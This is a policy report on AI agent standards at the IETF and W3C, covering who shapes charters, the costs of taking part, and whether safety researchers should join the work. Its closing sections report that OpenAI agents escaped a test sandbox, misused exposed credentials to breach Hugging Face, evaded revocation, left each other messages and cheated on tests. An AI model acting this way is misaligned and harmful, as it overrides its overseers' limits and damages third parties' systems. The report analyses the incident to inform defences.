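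Cisco's staff disagreed openly about the proposal, which Suresh Krishnan and Cullen Jennings of Cisco presented. Their colleague Richard Barnes suggested in the chat that it looked like a problem for applications rather than a protocol. Eliot Lear, also of Cisco, thought frameworks were risky and recalled one the IETF had published that arguably nobody had deployed. The minutes contain no clear criticism from Huawei's staff, which might reflect discipline or only mean that the critics stayed quiet.

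Only 110 people answered the last question, on whether they would implement the result, and 42 of them said yes. The other 258 people on the list did not answer, and they number several times more than any company could have sent.

### Questions about revocation and responsibility

Pamela Dingle of Microsoft raised revocation, and Naveed Ihsanullah of Identity Digital, which runs Internet domain registries, asked what happens afterwards. The charter referred identity questions to the OAuth and WIMSE groups, but the credentials those groups define last only while an agent is running. Ihsanullah asked whether the group's gap analysis would name "durable ownership" as a building block or assume that someone else was dealing with it.

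If the hotel agent had passed the traveller's details to a stranger and she found out months later, the agent's tokens would have long since expired, and the company behind it might have shut it down. She would need a record of who owned the agent when it shared her details, which no token in the booking provides.

Thomas Hardjono of MIT asked in the chat whether the framework would include a way to designate the legally liable owner, and said the American Bar Association was interested. The draft minutes record no reply to him or to Ihsanullah. Krishnan said he expected the OAuth group to deal with the more general question of what an agent may do. Zaheduzzaman Sarker of Nokia, another proponent, thought passing context between organisations was itself about traceability and accountability, and could hide some things at each boundary.

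Stephen Farrell, a former IETF security area director, worried about the authorization information that would build up along a chain of agents. He said nobody had shown that it could be handled safely, and that the group might do better to wait until someone had and then fill the gaps.

Neither OAuth nor WIMSE has taken on responsibility, which weakens the case for referring it to them. The July agent draft leaves it open for agents acting on their own behalf, and the OAuth charter does not mention ownership. Ihsanullah had anticipated this two days earlier, at the session on DAWN, the proposed group on how agents find one another. According to the minutes in IETF (2026), he asked that the group's requirements list the identity and accountability properties it depended on and settle who was responsible for each before protocol work began.

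The people who raised these points worked for Microsoft, a domain registry and a university. The draft minutes do not name any of the eleven civil-society attendees as a speaker, although their list of people active in the chat ends with "and others". One of the eleven was Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the lead author of the IETF's 2013 privacy guidance, who would have had no trouble getting the group to listen to her.

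### What happened to the two proposals

In its 1 September summary of the Vienna meeting, the IETF (2026) reported that discussion of agentproto was continuing on the mailing list. It has apparently announced no charter since then.

DAWN moved faster, although its session had gone no better. Eric Rescorla, who listed himself as independent, asked whether the IETF should do anything in the area at all. Farrell doubted that the Internet's naming system could answer queries such as finding an MRI scanner. Jonathan Rosenberg, an agentproto proponent, considered discovery across the whole Internet unsolvable and wanted the group to cover only discovery within a single organisation. Éric Vyncke, the responsible area director, said at the end that he was unsure whether DAWN would lead to a charter.

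The group had a charter by 22 October, according to IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), so Hayes's report that the charter had failed was wrong or premature. The group had also changed its name from "Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities" to "Discovery of Agents With Names", and the charter now focuses on how a client finds the public properties of AI resources.

Those who had asked for a narrower group included Rescorla and Farrell, who had no delegation behind them, and staff of Huawei, China Telecom and Cisco. Vyncke had insisted on a narrow scope from the beginning. He also told the session that discussion would take place in September and the leadership would decide in October, and the group kept to that timetable. The public record does not show whose request made the difference, but Vyncke is the best candidate because the steering group relies heavily on the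 responsible director when it considers a charter.

### Why attendance is a poor measure of influence

The table compares attendance with three other counts from the agentproto session. The speaker count includes presenters and people whose chat messages appear in the draft minutes.

| | Huawei | Cisco | China Mobile | Universities | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 31 | 18 | 16 | 32 | 11 |
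| Proponents | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Speakers | 5 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Responsible area director | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cisco had just over half as many attendees as Huawei, but eight speakers to Huawei's five. Charles Eckel, the area director responsible for agentproto, works for Cisco, as does Vyncke. There is no sign in either set of minutes that they favoured their employer, and as area directors they act for the IETF. But an area director can tell proponents what kind of charter has a chance of approval, which attendees can't do, however many a company sends.

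Ted Hardie, who did the most to change the discussion, gave no affiliation and does not appear in any of the columns. He argued that the group should stop talking about a "session layer" and describe how context passes between several parties who do not necessarily trust one another. He thought people working on MCP and A2A would then be less likely to see the proposal as a replacement for their protocols. Rosenberg said this had helped and restated the proposal in Hardie's terms. Farrell agreed, and Brian Trammell of Google agreed with the direction but warned that the word "context" would confuse AI researchers.

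Rough consensus lets individuals have this effect. Hardie's suggestion would have been just as good if he had been the only participant without a company behind him. It probably also helped that he knew the IETF's earlier call-setup protocols well enough to explain why they did not fit. A newcomer with the same idea might have struggled to put it in terms engineers would accept.

### What studies have measured

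Researchers usually study influence on standards by counting authors, e-mails or leadership posts, because the IETF and W3C publish all of these.

Authorship is closer to influence than attendance, since authors at least choose the words. An April 2024 table in the IETF's *Internet-Draft and RFC statistics* covers roughly 2,400 authors over one year, one of whom gave the American Civil Liberties Union as their employer. The IETF did not know the affiliation of 107 authors (4.5%), so this table is more complete than the Vienna list, where 11% were blank. But anyone can post a draft, so the number of authors is weak evidence of which drafts a group adopts.

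AI tools are also making this measure less reliable, because a company that wanted to look influential could now produce many drafts quickly. In *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, Nottingham told an IRTF group in July that working groups were being flooded with AI-generated drafts, and that some participants were sending long AI-assisted messages, a few of them with little or no human involvement.

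Working groups do most of their work between meetings, and their e-mail shows who takes part. *The WebStand Project* (2010) analysed 20,697 messages that 2,923 people sent to W3C lists between April 2002 and April 2006. IBM had about twice as many authors as Microsoft and twice as many W3C Recommendations. This suggests that more active companies produce more standards, but a company that already planned to write a standard would naturally send more people to discuss it.

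The same study had a problem like the Vienna blanks. It identified employers by e-mail address, which did not work for the 111 people who wrote from yahoo.com accounts. They sent 288 messages, fewer than three each, compared with an average of seven for all participants. Some of them were public researchers, so the data understated academic participation, which was low in any case.

*Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023) grouped people on the IETF's mailing lists by position rather than employer, as area directors, working-group chairs or ordinary participants, and followed their messages over time. Area directors made up less than 1% of the active population throughout. Communication between the levels became more diffuse, which might make cooperation between them harder. The finding suggests that a senior position does not automatically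 put someone at the centre of the discussion, but area directors have powers, such as blocking a charter, that are rarely visible in e-mail.

The best-known study of company influence at the IETF, the economist Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), examined why the IETF took longer to produce standards between 1993 and 2003, when the Internet was becoming a business. Simcoe measured how commercial a working group was by the share of its e-mail that came from company addresses, and compared standards with other IETF documents that had less at stake commercially. He linked the slowdown to conflicts between participants who would gain or lose from the choice of standard.

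*Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) used data on 2.4 million e-mails, 8,711 RFCs and 4,512 authors, and found that standards had become more complex and took longer to produce. It also tried to model which standards companies went on to use. Deployment is a better test of influence than publication, because a company can win every argument in a working group and still produce a standard that nobody deploys.

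None of these measures shows whether one participant changed a particular rule. Finding that out requires comparing successive versions of a text and tracing each change to the people who asked for it. This is slow, and it can fail even with a full archive, as it does for the OAuth charter's sentence on agents. But only this method would detect the influence of someone like Joe Andrieu, who would add little to a count of authors or attendees but whose small consultancy kept DID methods out of a W3C charter.

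### Do large companies bend the outcome?

People who worry about company dominance can point to how the agenda was set. All nine proponents worked for companies, and they decided which problems the charter would cover before anyone voted. The other participants could reject the scope, and did, but they had no easy way to add something the proponents had left out. Questions about ownership and liability were referred without a vote to other groups, which had not agreed to answer them.

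Money also matters after the vote, because a company with 31 people in the room can assign several of them to write and review drafts for two years. Some of the 137 people who offered to do this for agentproto will drop out when the work becomes tedious, and those whose employers pay them to continue are more likely to stay. Attendance may therefore predict influence over the life of a group better than it predicts influence at the first session.

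The opposing argument is that rival companies each have a reason to stop the others from writing a standard around their own products. The delays Simcoe found can be read as the time competitors need to reach a compromise none of them controls. Huawei, Cisco, Nokia and Alibaba jointly proposed agentproto, so no single company's product could define it. The vote on scope also suggests that a shared employer did not guarantee support.

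Implementers also have to attend for a standard to work. A session of only academics and consumer advocates could have written a strict revocation rule that no company would implement. Anthropic and OpenAI sent only three people between them, and none of the proponents worked for either. Their limited involvement was probably a greater threat to agentproto than the size of Huawei's delegation, because MCP and A2A already do much of what agentproto proposes and have their own communities outside the IETF.

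Rivalry between companies is a good protection against one of them writing the rules for the others. It helps much less when they all want the same thing, as they might with keeping detailed customer records or avoiding legal responsibility for what their agents do. The TLS dispute went well for users partly because some large companies wanted encryption for themselves. Durable ownership could turn out similarly, since Identity Digital runs registries and might gain if every agent's owner needed a registered name. If no company stands to gain from what users need, someone else has to keep raising the issue on the mailing list.

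## What participation costs and who pays for it

By far the largest cost of taking part is the income someone needs while raising an issue on a mailing list for several years. The IETF has no membership fee and publishes its documents for free. When it proposed its rates for 2026, the IETF (2025) called the meeting fee "the sole potential monetary cost of participation". This counts only what the IETF itself charges, and participants also need flights, hotels and working time.

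### A budget for one engineer

Suppose a non-profit in Washington, D.C., employs an engineer to follow agent standards during 2026. The IETF met three times that year, and the table shows the cost of a trip to each meeting. Figures with an asterisk are assumptions.

| | Shenzhen, March | Vienna, July | San Francisco, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration, lowest rate | $925 | $1,140 | $950* |
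| Hotel, seven nights | $1,190 | $1,540* | $2,300 |
| Flight* | $1,400 | $1,000 | $400 |
| Meals and local transport* | $560 | $560 | $560 |
| Total | $4,075 | $4,240 | $4,210 |

The first two registration fees come from the announcements for Shenzhen (IETF (2025)) and Vienna (IETF (2026)), and Vienna's includes tax. The San Francisco fee is the Vienna rate without the tax, assuming that rate still applied. The San Francisco hotel charged $279 a night plus 17.7% tax, according to IETF's *127 Meeting Venue and Hotels*. The Shenzhen hotel price is less reliable because it is the middle of a range in a venue directory, AMI Magazine's *Shangri-La Futian Shenzhen*. The engineer saves $1,000 on flights by staying in the United States in November, but the San Francisco hotel costs nearly twice as much as the one in Shenzhen.

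An engineer with a salary of $150,000 costs the non-profit $195,000 a year, including another 30% for benefits and payroll taxes. The next table breaks that cost down by the time the engineer spends on standards.

| | Remote only | Part-time | Full-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | One day a week | Half the week | The whole week |
| Salary and benefits* | $39,000 | $97,500 | $195,000 |
| IETF meetings | $804 (all online) | $4,774 (Vienna in person, two online) | $12,525 (all in person) |
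| OpenID Foundation dues | $0 | $250 | $250 |
| W3C dues | $0 | $0 | $7,900 |
| Total | $39,804 | $102,524 | $215,675 |

Pay makes up at least 90% of every total. If the engineer earned half as much, the full-time total would fall to about $118,000, and pay would still make up more than 80% of it. The totals leave out rent, management and fundraising, so a funder would have to give more than these amounts.

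The figures for non-profit dues come from the OpenID Foundation and W3C's *Membership Fees*, which gives the rate as of 1 April 2026. W3C membership is the only large optional expense, and the engineer could skip it by joining only the free community groups or taking part as an invited expert.

### Waivers, booking dates and night sessions

Anyone who cannot afford the remote fee can have it waived. IETF's *Meeting Registration Fee Waivers* sets no limit on the number of waivers and requires no check on eligibility. A waiver matters a great deal to a student or an unpaid volunteer, but it saves the non-profit only 2% of the remote-only budget.

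Help with attending in person is scarcer. In 2024 the IETF's chair had ten waivers for each meeting, which covered registration but not travel, according to the IETF wiki. For the Vienna meeting, a waiver would have covered about a quarter of the cost of the trip. The IETF's research arm, the IRTF, has its own waivers and some travel grants. IRTF's *Fee Waivers* requires applicants to name the research group they will attend and what they will contribute to it. Those waivers suit someone who works with the human rights research group better than someone who comes to debate OAuth.

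Newcomers also tend to pay more because they book later, while companies that send staff to every meeting can book early. The lowest Vienna rate ended on 1 June, ten days before the IETF approved the session on agent communication protocols, and the IETF planned to publish its preliminary agenda on 19 June. An engineer who waited to see whether the session would take place paid at least $1,416 with tax, the rate given in a later reminder (IETF, 2026), instead of $1,140.

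Taking part remotely can mean losing sleep, since a session at 2 p.m. in Shenzhen starts at 2 a.m. in Washington. The IETF rotates its meetings between regions partly to spread this burden, but a group may still settle the question an engineer cares about at the meeting with the worst hours for them. Someone attending for their employer can perhaps take the next morning off, but a volunteer probably has to go to work.

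Most participants have their employer's backing. In a 2021 IETF survey, 30% of respondents took part because their job required it and another 48% because their job allowed it, according to BTW Media's *IETF attendance fees and the price of a voice*. This is a secondhand account of a five-year-old survey, but it is consistent with the attendance list from Vienna, where company staff far outnumbered people from civil society.

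### Decisions between the main meetings

Traveling to the IETF's three main meetings each year may not be enough to participate effectively. The AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) is writing a vocabulary that websites can use to state how AI companies may use their content, for example to train models. Its session at the main meeting in Shenzhen was mostly a status report and ended after 25 minutes. Co-chair Mark Nottingham said there that the group made progress at interim meetings, which are held between the main ones, but little progress between interims, according to the *IETF 125 AIPREF Working Group Minutes* (2026).

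The next interim meeting, held over three days in Toronto in April, settled much more. *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (IETF AIPREF Working Group, 2026) records that at least five participants drafted definitions of AI models over lunch on the first day. In a poll on the second day, participants in the room favoured a broad definition of AI training over one limited to generative models. By the third day, the definition covered any use of content to produce or refine an AI model.

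The group also argued over whether to give examples of legitimate reasons for ignoring a website's preference, such as academic research and accessibility. One participant wanted to keep the examples because cautious libraries and universities would otherwise assume they had to comply. Another thought that making exceptions exceeded the group's charter. A library that had budgeted only for Shenzhen would have paid for long-distance travel to hear the status report and missed this argument.

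People could join the Toronto meeting online instead of travelling, and the group treated the meeting's decisions as preliminary until participants confirmed them on the mailing list. But someone who objects on the list has to work out what three days of discussion were about, and then persuade people who have already compromised with one another.

AIPREF planned an online meeting for June, two sessions in Vienna and another interim meeting in Europe, probably London, around the end of August. If the trips to Toronto and London each cost $2,500, they would add 2% to the full-time engineer's budget but roughly double what the part-time engineer spends on meetings.

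Public-interest engineers could also contribute during the slow periods between meetings. At the end of the first day in Toronto, the group asked everyone to review the proposed wording and file specific objections before the next session, but most participants have other work to return to. An engineer with two free days a week could draft text while nobody else was doing so, and the editors would probably welcome it.

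### Standing, manners and language

Outsiders need time to become effective. The human rights research group published its first major document almost three years after the group was proposed, and TLS 1.3 took four years. Engineers who haven't been through at least one such cycle may not know whose objection is serious or when a chair is about to call for consensus. For many years, the IETF also required meeting attendance from anyone who wanted to serve on the committee that selects its leaders.

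In July 2025 the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and rights groups, held a workshop in Geneva on human rights in standard-setting. According to their summary, *Private sector leadership in human rights-aligned standard-setting* (2025), participants blamed culture, complexity and cost for excluding civil society, small businesses and people from poorer countries. By "cost" they meant staff time and resources, consistent with the budget above. They also noted that a dominant company can make a standard unviable by refusing to implement it. Travel grants would not solve that problem. The summary does not identify speakers, so readers cannot tell which complaints came from companies and which from charities.

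The most detailed evidence on culture comes from the anthropologist Corinne Cath-Speth, who also publishes as Corinne Cath. In *Changing Minds and Machines*, Cath-Speth (2021) studied human rights advocates at the IETF and how its culture and working practices affected the way engineers received arguments about rights. She drew on fieldwork from 2017 to 2020 and 65 interviews. In a later chapter, Cath concluded that confrontational working practices systematically disadvantage women and people without commercial backing. In her slides, Cath (2021) attributes this to the IETF confusing open procedures with an accessible culture. One woman she interviewed had considered giving up and said, "I don't need this in my work environment too."

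Interviews like these can show how people get pushed out, but not how often it happens. Cath's fieldwork also ended in 2020, before the IETF adopted its current mix of in-person and online meetings. She studied advocates, who may meet more resistance than other newcomers because of what they argue for. Engineers can reply that blunt criticism is how they find flaws in a protocol, and that they are blunt with everyone. The banks that wanted to keep static RSA did get curt replies, but their staff were drawing a salary and came back for years.

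Bad manners therefore raise the cost of participation. If half the engineers a non-profit sends to the IETF give up after a year, it spends two first-year budgets, or about $205,000 at the part-time rate, for each one who stays.

Language excludes people before they encounter a standards body's manners. ECNL (2025), a guide for civil-society groups, warns that all IETF work is in English, is highly technical and often requires programming skills. It recommends starting with the research groups because some of them deal explicitly with human rights. This is a sensible way to learn, but an advocate who stays there will have little influence on the standards. At the human rights group's session in Vienna, the UN human rights office listed the dominance of English and a gender gap among its concerns, and called the Global South "dramatically underrepresented" (OHCHR, *Technical Standards and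 Human Rights*, 2026).

Visas and local law can also keep people from attending meetings. The IETF now checks requests for invitation letters more closely, because people with no connection to it have tried to obtain them, and it has apologised for the inconvenience. Before the Shenzhen meeting, the organisers first said that they would have to share only the names behind participants' network accounts. They later said that they also had to hand over log-in records, including times, IP addresses and part of each device's hardware address. According to the IETF notice, the network remained unfiltered and allowed VPNs, which hide what a user does online. Even so, a researcher who studies Chinese censorship might reasonably have decided not to attend.

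### Whether AI tools make it cheaper

At the OAuth group's June meeting, George Fletcher reported 32 recent drafts on agents and delegation. If each ran to 25 pages and a careful reader took three minutes a page, reading them once would take 40 hours. That is five weeks' work for an engineer who has one day a week for it. An AI model can summarise all of them in minutes and identify which ones mention revocation, so the engineer could use the time for the three or four that matter. Models can also help people who find it hard to write in English.

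The summaries have to be accurate, though. Hayes's report on DAWN's charter, which was wrong or premature, came from a site that appears to use AI reporters. A charity that relied on it might have stopped following the group just as its work began. Errors can also build up when one AI system summarises another's output. An AI agent compiled the draft minutes of the Vienna session on agent communication, and some readers will ask another model to summarise them.

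AI tools also give participants more to read. In July, Nottingham complained about working groups flooded with AI-generated drafts, which suggests that drafts have become much easier to write while reviewing one still takes an expert's time. Chairs who cannot read everything will probably favour authors they already know, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage. An advocate who sends long, polished messages may now also be mistaken for a bot.

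The savings are probably largest for the remote-only engineer, who mostly needs to notice problems early. They matter less in the full-time budget, because most of that money pays for an engineer to persuade people, which a summary does not do.

### Lowering the price of entry

Standards bodies could reduce these costs themselves, and W3C has considered it. W3C (2026) reported in its member survey that it had held "active discussion about membership fees and tiers" in response to the previous year's survey. It had also started a newsletter and quarterly calls for new members' representatives, but these help only organisations that have already joined. In April, American non-profits still paid $7,900, the same as when the Electronic Frontier Foundation resigned in 2017. Because of inflation, that is less in real terms, but the OpenID Foundation charges a non-profit about a thirtieth as much.

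W3C already adjusts its fees to a member's income and country. A small Indian company pays $1,905 a year and a large French one €59,500. A cheaper tier for civil-society groups would therefore fit the existing system. It would cost W3C little if few such groups are members now, and might raise revenue if enough joined.

Another approach is for the people who write a standard to do the first check themselves. The UN office told the Vienna session that ETSI, the European body that published the banks' variant of TLS, uses human rights checkpoints and checklists. A UN telecoms body is drafting guidelines with 15 screening questions to be asked before work starts, once a draft exists and again before adoption. Advocates could then concentrate on drafts that had raised a concern. But authors would be screening their own work, and a company with a commercial reason to keep detailed logs may not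 see them as a problem.

### Who could pay

The human rights group took three years to get from proposal to first document, which is a reasonable minimum for a funder to plan for. On the budget above, three years would cost about $650,000 for a full-time engineer or $310,000 for a half-time one. Few existing programmes are designed to fund that.

| Source of money | Amount and length | If it stops | Independence |
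|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation fellowship | About $60,000 for ten months in Ford and Mozilla's former Open Web Fellows programme | The fellow leaves, usually before a standard is finished | Free of vendors, but the foundation chooses the subject |
| Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency | Over €20 million in about its first two years, across all projects | Finished code and tests remain | Free of vendors, but depends on one government's budget |
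| EU grants to consumer and labour bodies | Recurring, under a 2012 regulation | Staff go, though the legal basis for funding remains | Strong against companies |
| Internet Society | Mostly training and events | Newcomers lose an introduction to the IETF | Fairly strong |
| A company that pays a fellow | A full salary for as long as the company wants | Work can end within weeks | Weak, unless a contract protects the fellow |

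The foundation and German figures are approximate. Ten months is long enough to learn how a working group operates, but the fellow then leaves just as they become useful. Foundations could fix this by funding fewer people for longer.

The Sovereign Tech Agency mainly commissions maintenance of open-source software, so it would more naturally pay for a test suite than for someone to attend meetings. For agent protocols this could be a good use of money, because the tests would remain useful after the contract ended. But a government is an awkward sponsor for someone who may have to oppose that government's demands for access to data.

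The EU has the most durable funding arrangement. Regulation 1025/2012 allows it to finance organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in European standardisation. This could pay for a consumer advocate at ETSI, but it is not aimed at the IETF or W3C, where most of the work on agents takes place. The EU has also funded individual experts, including at those two bodies, through StandICT.eu, which distributed roughly €3 million over three years. That would pay for about five full-time engineers on the budget above, but the project split it into many small grants, which rarely replace a salary.

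The Internet Society has introduced more than 300 policymakers to the IETF's work, according to Digital Watch's session summary, *Networking Session #138 IAB Tech & Policy*. This kind of training helps officials understand standards but doesn't pay anyone to write them. The programmes listed on the Internet Society Foundation's website include research and technical communities, but none has "standards" in its name. The Internet Society also helps to fund the IETF and gets most of its income from the .org registry, so a large fall in that income would affect everyone at the IETF.

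Company money is the easiest to find because companies already pay for most participation. The OpenID Foundation's white paper, to which WorkOS contributed Tobin South's time, shows that the results can be useful. The greater risk is that a fellow avoids subjects on which the sponsor is vulnerable, such as who is liable for an agent's mistakes, rather than that the sponsor dictates what the fellow writes. Companies can also change their minds quickly. BTW Media reports that work-related reasons were among the main ones people gave in the 2021 survey for leaving the IETF. A company that wanted to fund credible work could give a charity three years' money in advance and let the charity choose the engineer and the subjects.

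IETF participants speak as individuals, so engineers keep the standing they build there, whoever paid for their time. A non-profit that spends $650,000 on one person's experience can lose all of it when that person takes a better-paid job at a vendor. This is not always a loss to the public. Alissa Cooper moved from the Center for Democracy & Technology to Cisco and chaired the IETF, and by the Vienna session she was working for a public-interest group again. A non-profit could keep some of the value by having two engineers share the work part-time, so that one would still know the working group if the other left. Together they would cost about $205,000 a year, slightly less than one full-time engineer with W3C membership.

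## Whether AI safety researchers should spend time on agent standards

Few people work on AI safety, so moving any of them to standards work leaves fewer for other safety work. Stephen McAleese tallied the field's organisations in 2025 and estimated that they employed about 1,100 full-time staff, roughly 600 of them in technical research. The number is probably higher now, but ten people sent to standards bodies would still be close to 1% of the field.

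The case for sending some of them has four premises:

1. The defaults that a protocol starts with tend to persist.
2. One more participant can change those defaults.
3. The changed features reduce serious harm.
4. The work does more good than whatever the researcher would otherwise have done.

All four have to hold. Cihon, a governance researcher then at Oxford, argued for the first two in a 2019 report. Researchers who design identity systems for agents mostly argue for the third, and the fourth has the least support.

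### Whether early defaults persist

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, cite the Border Gateway Protocol as a warning. Networks use this protocol to tell one another which Internet addresses they can reach, but it doesn't stop them from making false claims. In 2008 an Internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally sent out such a claim and took YouTube down worldwide. Engineers have since designed a version with verifiable claims, but networks have been slow to adopt it. A network that leaves a common protocol risks losing traffic and may gain little until enough others have moved too.

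Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, adds a political reason to start early. Mobile phone standards became more contested with each generation, until the United States and China were openly competing over 5G. He expected AI standards to become more contested too and advised researchers to take part while the stakes were low. For agents, that period may already be over, since 368 people attended the Vienna session on agent protocols.

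The first premise is fairly strong for the identity and authorization standards that new agent protocols reuse, but weak for the protocols built on top of them, which change too quickly for their defaults to last. MCP started without authentication, added OAuth, and then accepted a proposal to remove sessions, all in about two years. A researcher who had spent 2025 improving its session rules would have wasted the year. But MCP's maintainers borrowed OAuth, which is much older, instead of inventing a replacement. OAuth's token exchange standard, from 2020, doesn't specify whether a new token may outlast the old one, and the agent draft that WIMSE adopted six years later inherited that gap.

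People can also replace a bad default later. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *IDs for AI Systems* that encrypted Web connections became normal without a central authority to enforce them, because browsers, search engines and other organisations pushed for them. Browser makers could pressure websites by changing what users saw. Safety researchers cannot apply similar pressure, so they have more reason than browser makers to act before a standard is finished.

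### What one more participant adds

Cihon lists four things people need to influence a standard: technical expertise, money, timely information and knowledge of how the institution works. He thought AI researchers had the first two but lacked the others. Among leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft then sat on the US committee that contributes to the International Organization for Standardization's work on AI, and none sat on the British equivalent.

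The main objection to the second premise is that vendors already want authentication. Staff of OpenAI and Anthropic now write IETF drafts on agent identity. Merchants want to know which agent they are dealing with, and companies selling agents want merchants to accept them. Standards will probably include signed requests whether or not an outsider spends a year arguing for them.

The history of one academic proposal shows the limits of vendors' interest. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed extending OAuth and OpenID Connect with three linked tokens.

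1. An ID token identifies the user, as in an ordinary sign-in.
2. An agent token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
3. A delegation token, which the user signs, authorises that agent to act for that user. It should also carry conditions such as an expiry time or an address for checking revocation.

Vendors' engineers have since built the WIMSE draft on the same family of standards, but in that draft the authorization server signs the token, so the user never holds proof of what they agreed to. Tobin South went on to edit the OpenID Foundation's white paper on agents, so academic work did reach a standards body, most easily where vendors wanted the same thing.

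Vendors may resist some features. Chan and colleagues note in the infrastructure paper that large social media companies have not offered users fine-grained controls over their feeds, such as a way to see less sensational content, which could reduce advertising revenue. An AI company might likewise hesitate to let people limit how their agents shop or view advertisements. Cihon made the related point that research practices are too far removed from sales for customers to demand standards for them.

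So an extra participant matters most where companies share an interest that differs from the user's. Even there, the chance of success is modest. Joe Andrieu and Ted Hardie changed the direction of agent and identity work almost single-handedly, but both already knew their standards communities well. A newcomer from an AI safety organisation would probably have a lower chance of success in the first year.

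### Whether the features reduce serious harm

The best safety argument for these standards is that they do not depend on the agent behaving well. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as a folder the agent may read but not change. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits without understanding what the agent is trying to do, so an agent that is misaligned or has been tricked by a malicious web page still cannot change the folder. South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too unreliable to be the only limit, because people and models interpret phrases like "sensitive data" differently.

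Identifiers could help after something goes wrong. If an agent splits a harmful task among several agents it creates, linked identifiers would let an investigator trace those agents back to the first one. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) adds that identifiers could supply statistics on how often agents operate in high-risk settings, which governments otherwise have to guess at.

There is little evidence yet that standards for agents work in practice. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether identity and permission systems for agents would be effective at scale. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards, found no widely deployed token format with a delegation chain that a service can verify cryptographically, so researchers cannot yet measure the benefit of this feature.

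Some safety researchers worry that people could lose control of society through many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how this could happen. It likens its scenario to an earlier one in which competition pushes institutions to automate their work and to prefer trading with other automated companies because it is faster. Agent standards matter here if they determine whether requiring a person's approval is a competitive disadvantage. For example, a hotel will prefer a customer whose agent books instantly to one who has to approve the booking first. If every agent had to wait for approval of large purchases, the customer who wants to approve them would not be at a disadvantage.

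This connection is speculative. Chan and colleagues deliberately leave diffuse effects such as mass unemployment out of their infrastructure paper, and describe infrastructure as a platform for policies and norms, not a complete solution. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Even if the scenario is right, revocation may not help much. The traveller can withdraw her agent's authority, but if hotels deal only with agents, she will soon have to appoint another.

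### The Hugging Face intrusion as a hard case

The main difficulty for the third premise is that a service that checks only for a valid credential will admit whoever holds one. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards escaped their isolated environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had delegated this task to them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they combined valid user credentials they found exposed on the Internet with previously unknown software flaws.

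| Feature | What it might have reduced | What it could not have done |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The time needed to work out whose agents they were | Stop agents that present someone else's credentials |
| Limits on delegated authority | The usefulness of the exposed credentials | Close unknown flaws in software |
| Revocation | Further use of credentials once someone noticed | Help before anyone noticed, or block other routes |

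Identity would have helped mostly with the investigation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July and stated that the company did not know which model was behind the agents. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. If every request from OpenAI's network had carried a signature, Hugging Face might have known immediately whom to call. But OpenAI had little reason to arrange for signatures because it had not meant these agents to reach the Internet, and escaping agents cannot be relied on to identify themselves.

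*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without registering them all. The investigator puts distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the agent's vendor searches its records for that text. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them, and a second kind survived paraphrasing. This should appeal to privacy advocates, because agents would not have to reveal an identity at every site. However, the method needs a vendor that keeps records and cooperates, so it cannot trace an open model that someone runs on their own computers.

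If the exposed credentials had been short-lived and tied to a private key, as the WIMSE draft recommends, they would have been useless to the agents that found them. But the agents were persistent and found several ways around their restrictions, so this might have delayed them rather than stopped them.

Revocation had even clearer limits. By 8 July OpenAI had revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the internal service they were misusing, but the agents regained Internet access by another route that same day. Hugging Face used revocation successfully, but as part of a clean-up that included fixing the flaws and rebuilding the affected machines.

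Much of what went wrong was beyond what any protocol could address. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for cheating on tests, that they rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and that they adopted goals from one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed several warning signs before the breach. In late May, one internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages, but the people who handled the July response did not know how significant this was. A standard that specifies the format of warnings cannot ensure that a company understands them.

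The incident does support one kind of standard that has received little attention, which would give investigators an agreed right to the records so that they could choose which dates to cover. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, analysed the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period left out the agents' first message, on 12 May, and 19 July, when they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

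### Speed and the alternatives

The agents went from a first message to control of that cluster in under ten weeks. The WIMSE draft took about six months from first posting to adoption, and a finished standard could take years more. The main reason to doubt the fourth premise is that by the time a rule is final, agents may be able to get around the software that enforces it.

Part of the reply is that companies do not always wait for a final standard. MCP's maintainers have taken an extension from proposal to launch in about two months. Limits enforced by ordinary software also do not become outdated when models improve, as tests of dangerous capabilities can. If a token has a $400 limit and the hotel checks it correctly, a better model still cannot spend more than that with it. But the Hugging Face agents also attacked the software around the credentials, which weakens this reply.

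The researchers who propose agent infrastructure are cautious about how much effort it deserves. In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended only "limited experimentation" with agent IDs. A year later they noted that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas tools for overseeing an agent or undoing its actions help immediately, even if few companies adopt them. They suggested that people with very limited resources might focus on these tools, but took no explicit stance on priorities. That suggestion would apply to an AI safety organisation with five staff.

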